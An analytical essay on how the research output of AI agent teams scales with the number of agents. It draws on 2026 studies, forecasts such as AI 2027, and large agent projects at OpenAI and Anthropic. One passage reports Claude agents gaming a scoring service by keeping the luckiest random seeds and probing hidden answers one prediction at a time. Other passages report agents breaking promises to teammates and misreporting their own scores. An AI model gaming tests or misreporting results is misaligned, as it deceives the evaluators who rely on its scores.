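The simplest way to use extra copies is to let each one attempt the whole task alone and keep the best result. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the game FT09 in 6 of 64 trials, or 9.4%. At that rate, at least one of three independent agents would solve it 26% of the time, and at least one of five would solve it 40%. On another game, LP85, all 64 trials failed, and repeated attempts help little when the chance of success per attempt is that close to zero.

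Many research tasks produce a score rather than a pass or fail. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σ × a(N), where a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. The first ten attempts raise the expected best score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, and the next ninety add only about one more.

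Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a similar levelling off in practice. They ran about 100 separate agents on each of 12 tasks, including writing fast code for AI chips and completing mathematical proofs. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and usually had 12 hours each. On every task, the best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 agents brought.

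Somebody also has to recognise the best attempt. Suppose that 1% of attempts are right and another 1% are wrong but pass the test. Half of the attempts that pass are then wrong, so the company can't pick a right one more than half the time, however many attempts it runs. If q is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share that are wrong but pass, the limit is q/(q + f). A better test raises this limit by reducing f.

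Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, show how much the scoring method can affect a team of agents. They tested their system, built mostly at Meta, on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and ranked its agents against the human entrants. When eight agents reported their own test scores, they beat about 57% of entrants after 24 hours and did no better after 72 hours. When the researchers scored every solution on hidden data, the agents beat 72% of entrants after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Luck and bugs had distorted some of the self-reported scores, which misdirected the agents' search for better solutions.

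Agents can also exploit a weak test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let a group of Claude agents submit unlimited results to a scoring service. The agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and they worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A larger group has more chances to find such loopholes.

In RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from 2024, METR compared the best of several AI attempts with sustained work by human experts. With two hours in total per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead because they gained more from the extra time.

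### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Cooperating agents can split a task instead of repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison at matched compute. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Task | Organisation | Change from a single agent |
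|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | One agent coordinates the others | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents exchange messages directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | Every kind of team tested | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis breaks up into questions that agents can answer separately. In the planning game, each step has to fit the steps before it, so no agent can do its part without knowing the rest of the plan. Dividing the token budget also leaves each agent fewer tokens to reason with. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

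These percentages measure how well a task was done, not how quickly, so they don't convert to an exponent. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results accounts for only 37% of the variation, so it would be an unreliable basis for predicting what 30 times as many agents could do.

Parallel work on software is also difficult when two changes touch the same code. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 such tasks in *CooperBench*. Each agent had to add one feature to a program, and the two features were compatible but usually overlapped. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. Each agent in a pair had its own allowance of 100 actions for the same total workload, so the pairs didn't fail for lack of resources.

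Messages between the agents reduced conflicts in the code but didn't make the pairs more successful. Agents broke promises, ignored questions, and did work that their partner had already warned them about. A pair that succeeds half as often as one agent produces no more working code per hour, even if it finishes in half the time, so its exponent is zero at best. Across all five models tested, pairs succeeded 30% less often on average, which gives an exponent of at most 0.49 under the same generous assumption about time.

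Both studies used models from 2025, and current models may cooperate better. *CooperBench* also chose tasks that are likely to cause conflicts, whereas a manager would try not to give such tasks to different agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies larger teams of agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This is a measure of cost, though, and a company in a hurry might accept spending more on tokens.

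### Teams that share what they find

Agents can also each work on the whole task and share what they discover. Park and colleagues gave each team a shared folder and asked its members to try different approaches. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, teams of five succeeded in 8.0% of attempts, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the teams would have taken 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. In 65% of attempts, the teams solved LP85, the game that none of the 64 single agents solved.

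The result in the same game depends heavily on the number of moves allowed, because each agent needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing. A single agent with five times the normal allowance of moves did far worse on LP85 than a team of five with the normal allowance each, which would put λ above 1. When the researchers divided one normal allowance among five agents, the team did worse than a single agent, which puts λ below 1.

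In a test closer to research, a team of four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that reads handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes. The team beat the best human result, 2,461 bytes, after about 20 hours and finished at 1,957 bytes. It therefore took less than 20 hours to beat the best result a lone agent reached in 96 hours. This means the team progressed at least as fast as one agent working at 4.8 times the normal speed, which implies a λ of at least 1.13, though both estimates are based on very few runs.

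Hambardzumyan and colleagues offer a steadier comparison because they varied the number of agents and followed them all for 72 hours. The table gives the average percentage of human entrants that the agents beat, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, building on each other's solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
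| 8, building on each other's solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, working alone | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did as well in three hours as one did in 24, so they were equivalent to one agent working eight times as fast, which gives a λ of 1.5. Going from four agents to eight added almost nothing. By interpolation, the extra four made the team about 1.13 times as fast at the 24-hour mark, which gives a λ of 0.18, and at 72 hours they made no difference. The margins of error are too wide to take the 0.18 literally. Still, the researchers' fitted formula predicts a gain of about four points from the second four agents after 24 hours, and the measured gain was 0.6, so it would be unwise to extend the formula to 30 agents.

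Every agent in this experiment had its own chip, so these exponents are closer to λ than to p. With a fixed number of chips, the gain from extra agents would be smaller.

Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 100 agents. The agents posted results on a forum, with no one directing the work. One of the 12 tasks was to fill in missing proofs in a large computer-checked proof of Carleson's theorem. Its score converts naturally to the exponent scale because it is the share of those missing proofs that the agents completed.

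| Agents, with 12 hours each | Proofs completed | Compared with one agent | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1 | |
| Best of 10 working alone | 12.2% | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
| One team of 10 | 23.2% | 6.6 times | 0.82 |
| Best of 100 working alone | 19.0% | 5.4 times | 0.37 |
| Best of ten teams of 10 | 54.8% | 16 times | 0.60 |

With an exponent of 0.60, 30 times as many agents would produce 7.6 times the output. AI 2027's allowance for scarce compute lowers the exponent to about 0.34, which gives 3.2 times the progress, close to the forecast's factor of 3. But teams gained more on this task than on any other. Teammates add little on tasks that an agent can do well alone, and when the researchers switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents finished about a point ahead of teams on the same task.

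On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a single team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two of the tasks 100 agents working independently also beat it. The experiments included only one or two teams of each size. The forum also stopped listing all its posts when teams became that large, which may explain some of the decline.

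On three tasks, teams whose members could communicate only through a manager agent did worse than agents working alone, because they spent time waiting for instructions. But Kim and colleagues found a coordinator very useful for financial analysis, where it could hand out separate questions.

### The trouble with one long session

A λ above 1 is suspicious because it means that four agents achieve more than one agent working four times as fast, even though the fast agent could do everything the four do, one after another, and remember all of it. The likely explanation is that current agents get worse the longer they work, so giving one agent more hours is inefficient.

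*ResearchGym* (2026) reports that single agents working on AI research tasks typically stop improving after about nine hours. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds the same pattern across four benchmarks, with long sessions eventually improving no faster than fresh, independent attempts would. On one task used by Wang and colleagues, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours scored 57.4, while the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6, so the pair gained from having a second try rather than from communicating.

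*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents stall. As an agent's record of past attempts grew, its changes to the program shrank from about 100 lines to a few. Deleting everything in the record except the best solution so far let the agent make progress again.

The main comparison was between one agent and four separate agents with the same total spending. The four agents did better on three tasks and tied with the single agent on the fourth, training a small language model. By the earlier reasoning, a tie at equal cost implies a λ of 1, but if the single agent stalled early, it might have done just as well with a quarter of the money.

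A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. The researchers took agents that had stalled on a programming contest, deleted their records so that they started fresh, and gave each agent 30 more proposals. They ran the test with either one agent or four.

| Fresh agents | Average improvement | Compared with one | Exponent | At 30 times the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 1 | | |
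| 4 working alone | 7.0% | 1.6 times | 0.32 | 3.0 times |
| 4 sharing solutions | 9.2% | 2.0 times | 0.52 | 5.8 times |

Each row averages only three runs, and the team's results varied widely. The single agent also started from a lower score, where improvements were probably easier, which would make the exponents too low. But the exponents fall back into the range that forecasters assume when the stalling is removed, which is a reason to distrust the values above 1. If future agents can work for weeks without getting stuck, much of the apparent advantage of small teams will disappear.

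### Copies that have the same idea

Agents running the same model tend to start with the same idea. Wen and colleagues studied this with nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. In five days, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. Two of the researchers had closed 23% after spending a week tuning known methods.

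The researchers ran the nine agents with and without giving each a different starting direction. Without one, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. With different directions, which were only vague suggestions, they kept exploring, improved faster and ended with a better result. Both groups had nine agents, so the difference came from variety rather than the number of agents.

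In later work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, Anthropic found that 98% of the methods its agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) relied on one published technique. This repetition wasn't all wasted effort, because the agents kept refining the technique and it worked.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents assigned to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Within an hour all four had chosen the same public dataset, and the few alternatives they tried later scored lower. After 104 hours their model slightly outscored the version released by the raw model's developer. The paper still names the small number of different ideas as the clearest limit on the team.

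Telling agents what the others are doing doesn't always prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* describes two agents that built the same feature from the same starting code and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

Sharing can reduce variety because agents copy the leader. In one of Wang and colleagues' teams, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) separates the effect of sharing from that of different roles, on tasks that involve speeding up code for AI chips. Agents that shared and had different roles produced code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents working alone, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than code from agents that only shared. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles produced code about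 10% slower than not sharing.

Shared mistakes are a separate problem from shared ideas. If every pair of copies has errors with correlation r, the average judgement of N copies is only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r at 0.3, 30 copies are worth 3.1 judges, and a million are worth 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which teams of identical agents stopped improving as their outputs became more alike, and in which debating agents adopted a wrong majority view. A reliable test makes this less important, since a wrong answer fails however many copies believe it.

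### The experiment Trammell proposed

Trammell proposed an experiment in which groups of AI agents of increasing size work on NanoGPT training, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Every group would get the same amount of time. Improvements get harder to find as research goes on, so if larger groups also ran for longer, it would be unclear whether their progress slowed because of crowding or because the easy ideas had run out. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change the group size at which crowding begins.

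The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient test for teams of AI agents because people already compete in it. Contestants train a small language model to a set level of quality on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. According to METR (2026), AI agents had earned four of the recent records by April 2026. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, which can be used to judge how much a group of agents has achieved.

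AI companies have tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun without varying the number of agents. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. A later Prime Intellect study compared different models.

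Two other groups varied the number of chips instead. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many machines, gave one agent 16 chips to improve a small training script. The agent reached the same quality nine times as fast as a simulated run that did one experiment at a time, which gives an exponent of 0.79 on chips. *AutoScientists* (2026) kept its team of agents the same and found that four chips completed experiments 2.18 times as fast as one, which gives an exponent of 0.56. These figures help in judging how much scarce chips slow research, but AI 2027 supposes many more agents with no more chips.

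The closest experiment to Trammell's is by Wang and colleagues, who ran up to 100 agents for a fixed 12 hours. The next closest is by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who ran up to eight agents over 72 hours. In both, each agent had its own equipment for testing solutions. Measuring p directly would require increasing the number of agents while keeping the total number of chips the same, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A good version would also include a single agent that runs for longer, with regular fresh starts, to measure λ.

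### Is the sameness discount reasonable?

AI 2027 multiplies its speedup by 0.25 to 0.95, with a midpoint of 0.49, because its AI researchers are nearly all copies of each other. The agents in most of these experiments are also copies, so the measured gains already reflect any loss from their similarity. Applying the multiplier to an exponent from such an experiment would count that loss twice.

These results are most fairly compared with AI 2027's combined factor for numbers and sameness, about 1.5, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.2 without the allowance for scarce compute. λ was 0.32 and 0.52 for the contest restarts, and 0.37 to 0.82 for the proofs. So AI 2027's combined guess looks too pessimistic for small groups with a reliable test, but not when compared with the step from four agents to eight in the Kaggle competitions or with a single team of 100.

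Some experiments isolate the effect of variety by keeping the number of agents the same. A team of 100 scored 77% to 93% as high as the best of ten separate teams of ten, which had less opportunity to copy each other. Agents that shared results but didn't have different roles wrote code that ran at 66% to 99% of the speed of code by agents with roles. All of these values are above AI 2027's midpoint of 0.49, and the highest is slightly above the top of its range.

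These experiments probably understate the loss from running copies in parallel. First, a small shortfall in score can mean a large loss of time. In the Kaggle competitions, for example, the single agent needed three times as long to gain its last seven points. Second, both sides of each comparison used copies of one model, so the comparisons don't measure the loss from blind spots that all copies share. Different instructions can make copies try different approaches, but they can't remove those blind spots.

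For research that can be scored reliably, a discount of about 0.8 seems more likely than 0.49, because a company can easily give its agents different directions. That would raise AI 2027's step-by-step estimate from 26 to 42. A discount near 0.25 is still possible for decisions that no quick test can check, such as which large training run to attempt next. To measure the discount for these decisions, researchers would have to compare a team of copies with a team of different models that are equally good on their own, on a problem that takes months to answer.

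## Large agent teams and AI companies in practice

AI companies have run teams far larger than the 100 agents in the biggest controlled test, and some of these teams have solved famous problems. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Anthropic used dozens of agents to rewrite the long human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It later repeated the project with 1,000 agents (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

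| Project | Agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | chose the problem |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | assigned versions of the problem, moved agents between problems, passed ideas between groups |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | supplied a planning platform and set occasional priorities |
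| Anthropic, the same theorem again | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | supplied 60 statements to prove, some definitions and 47 results already proved |

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. On 1 September, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open ones after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that its speed can become infinite.

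A group of nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the other groups. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

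The work was therefore less parallel than one might assume from the number of agents. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so the agents that built on it had at most the last 38 of the 88 hours. OpenAI also switched them to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. Brooks's formula gives about 50 million pairs for 10,000 workers. If each message went to one recipient, more than nine in ten of those pairs never exchanged a message. The agents evidently didn't need the dense communication that makes Brooks's formula a concern for large teams.

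They also wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the slow setting in Dean's hardware calculation. Some probably joined later, which would make the true average per agent higher. The whole team averaged about 410,000 tokens a second, 0.5% of the rate AI 2027 forecasts for OpenBrain's copies in March 2027.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. A company might well spend that much on a famous problem even if it expected the last few thousand agents to add very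 little, so the team's size is weak evidence that every agent was useful.

### Dividing a long proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's Lean version is also a very large software project, with about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of code.

Anthropic's early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that they also duplicated work. The successful attempt used the laboratory's platform, Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that its proof depends on. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, or use the graph to find unproved statements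 that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same code.

Prove2Me is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. With it, a group of agents that had been getting in each other's way finished its task, although nobody measured how many more agents it made useful.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the agents' work. Before starting on a statement, agents usually had others check that it was true, which caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the fourth day, one noticed that a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months, though a colleague expected the lemma to take days. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest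 of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. Poor estimates do less harm when idle agents can pick up whatever work is ready than when assignments are fixed.

People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. A researcher sometimes told the agents which part to finish first.

For the repeat, Anthropic removed both Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance. It made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead split up the problem, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent had its own virtual machine. When agents had shared a single machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

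The thousand agents finished 9.2 times as fast as the original team. If the original team's "dozens" of agents meant 50, the team had grown 20-fold, which would give an exponent of 0.74. But the second team had a newer model, 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of milestones. It needed only a third as many tokens, so much of the gain came from having less work to do.

The token counts allow a rough correction. The first team wrote 6 billion tokens in 11 days, or about 6,300 a second. The second wrote about 2 billion in 28.7 hours, or about 19,400 a second. So 20 times as many agents produced only about three times as much text per second, which implies an exponent of 0.37. Each of the thousand agents averaged 19 tokens a second, compared with about 126 for each of the first team's 50. The agents on the larger team may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a file or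 for another agent to finish a lemma. The two models may also have run at different speeds, and the figure of 50 agents is a guess, so neither exponent is strong evidence.

### What the last thousand agents added

OpenAI did not measure the return to extra agents, which would have required giving the same problem, model and hints to a smaller team. Its groups varied in size, but they also worked on different versions of the problem and tried different approaches. The table gives what a test with a team of 1,000 might have shown, assuming that the labour exponent λ is constant over this range.

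| Time 1,000 agents would have needed | λ | Time saved by going from 9,000 agents to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 1 | 10 hours |
| 12 days | 0.5 | 5 hours |
| 6 days | 0.2 | 2 hours |
| 88 hours | 0 | none |

The actual run is consistent with every row. Even a second run with 9,000 agents wouldn't show which row is right, because luck could easily change the finishing time by more than ten hours. A group needs only one good idea to succeed, and that idea may come early or late.

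Companies also tend to announce the projects that work, so public examples of large agent teams often leave out the ones that got nowhere. OpenAI started on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, though this isn't a fair success rate because it moved agents away from the others.

Anthropic's helper agents claimed their own tasks from a database and still produced a single coherent proof. The runs therefore rule out the most pessimistic view of parallel work, that coordination problems must overwhelm thousands of agents working together.

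Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, which is partly why Greenblatt chose it for his thought experiment about copies. A computer can check a finished proof, so it catches a mistake even if every copy makes it, although GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. Mathematicians also don't have to train a test model to find out whether a lemma is true, so their agents need chips for reasoning and running Lean but hardly any for experiments.

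An exponent measured on proofs would therefore be closer to λ than to the overall exponent p. Even if agents could divide AI research perfectly (λ = 1), AI 2027's estimate of how much scarce compute slows research implies that 30 times as many agents would speed it up by a factor of only 7.

### Programs and security flaws

There is less evidence on large coding teams. The newsletter issue *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic found teams of Claude Mythos agents write large programs three times as fast as a single agent, but it doesn't give the size of the teams. The exponent would be 0.79 for a team of four, which is very good, but 0.48 for ten and only 0.24 for a hundred. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the newer model with helping engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which is even harder to convert into an exponent.

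Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do in areas such as computer security, provides a more useful comparison. It had one set of agents search for security flaws as a coordinated group and another set search independently, with each agent in a part of the code that the researchers had assigned. In the core parts of the code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

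Coordination didn't make the search much cheaper, but it changed what the agents found. The coordinated agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because an agent that misses one doesn't hold up the others. Anthropic notes that coordination is a bigger problem when agents rely on each other's work, as when they build one large program.

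Demirer and coauthors found that AI's effect shrinks at the stages of reviewing code and deciding what to release, which people still have to do in most companies. The experience of ordinary software firms can't be used to test AI 2027's estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research fivefold, because that speedup depends mostly on getting more out of the chips used for experiments. Their experience may also understate what an AI company could do once it trusts AI to review code, the way Anthropic's agents reviewed each other's statements in the Fermat project.

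### An AI company at twice its former pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

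The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

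METR tentatively credits AI help with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR does think, however, that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

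Compute for experiments is separate from training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips as well. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs doubled, progress would double too, with 55% of the gain attributed to labour. Taking 55% of METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44%. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the company's actual figures could overturn the argument.

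Even a firm figure for AI's contribution wouldn't separate the effect of more copies from the effect of faster work. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling the pace with research compute fixed takes 3.5 times the effective labour. Anthropic could get that by making each researcher 3.5 times as fast or, if λ is 0.5, by adding enough agents to make the workforce 12 times as large. If λ is 0.3, the workforce would have to be about 67 times as large. Better models, longer working hours and better research ideas could also have contributed, and METR's estimate is consistent with all of these explanations.

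METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) This is evidence against a ceiling just above the present pace. It is weaker evidence about the parallelization penalty, because an exponent of 0.3 doesn't look like a bottleneck from inside a company. Adding agents still helps, though by less than managers might hope.

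Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By Greenblatt's equation, each further doubling of the pace would require another 3.5-fold increase in effective labour, or a 12-fold increase in agents if λ is 0.5 and nothing else improves. Anthropic can keep doubling the pace only if its agents also become faster and more capable, or if it gets many more chips.

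Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She thinks the company has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators find it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July.

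Mowshowitz puts the twofold pace several months ahead of AI 2027. But METR measured all progress, including progress from more chips, while AI 2027's speedup covers only software and compares research with and without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If chips also contribute half of normal progress, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the software speedup is about 2.3. AI 2027's scenario has a software speedup of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.3 in October 2026 would put Anthropic a little ahead.

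With AI's share at 44%, the same calculation gives a software speedup of about 1.6, which is closer to the story's figure for early 2026. Whether Anthropic is ahead of or behind AI 2027 therefore depends on how much of its progress came from extra chips for experiments.
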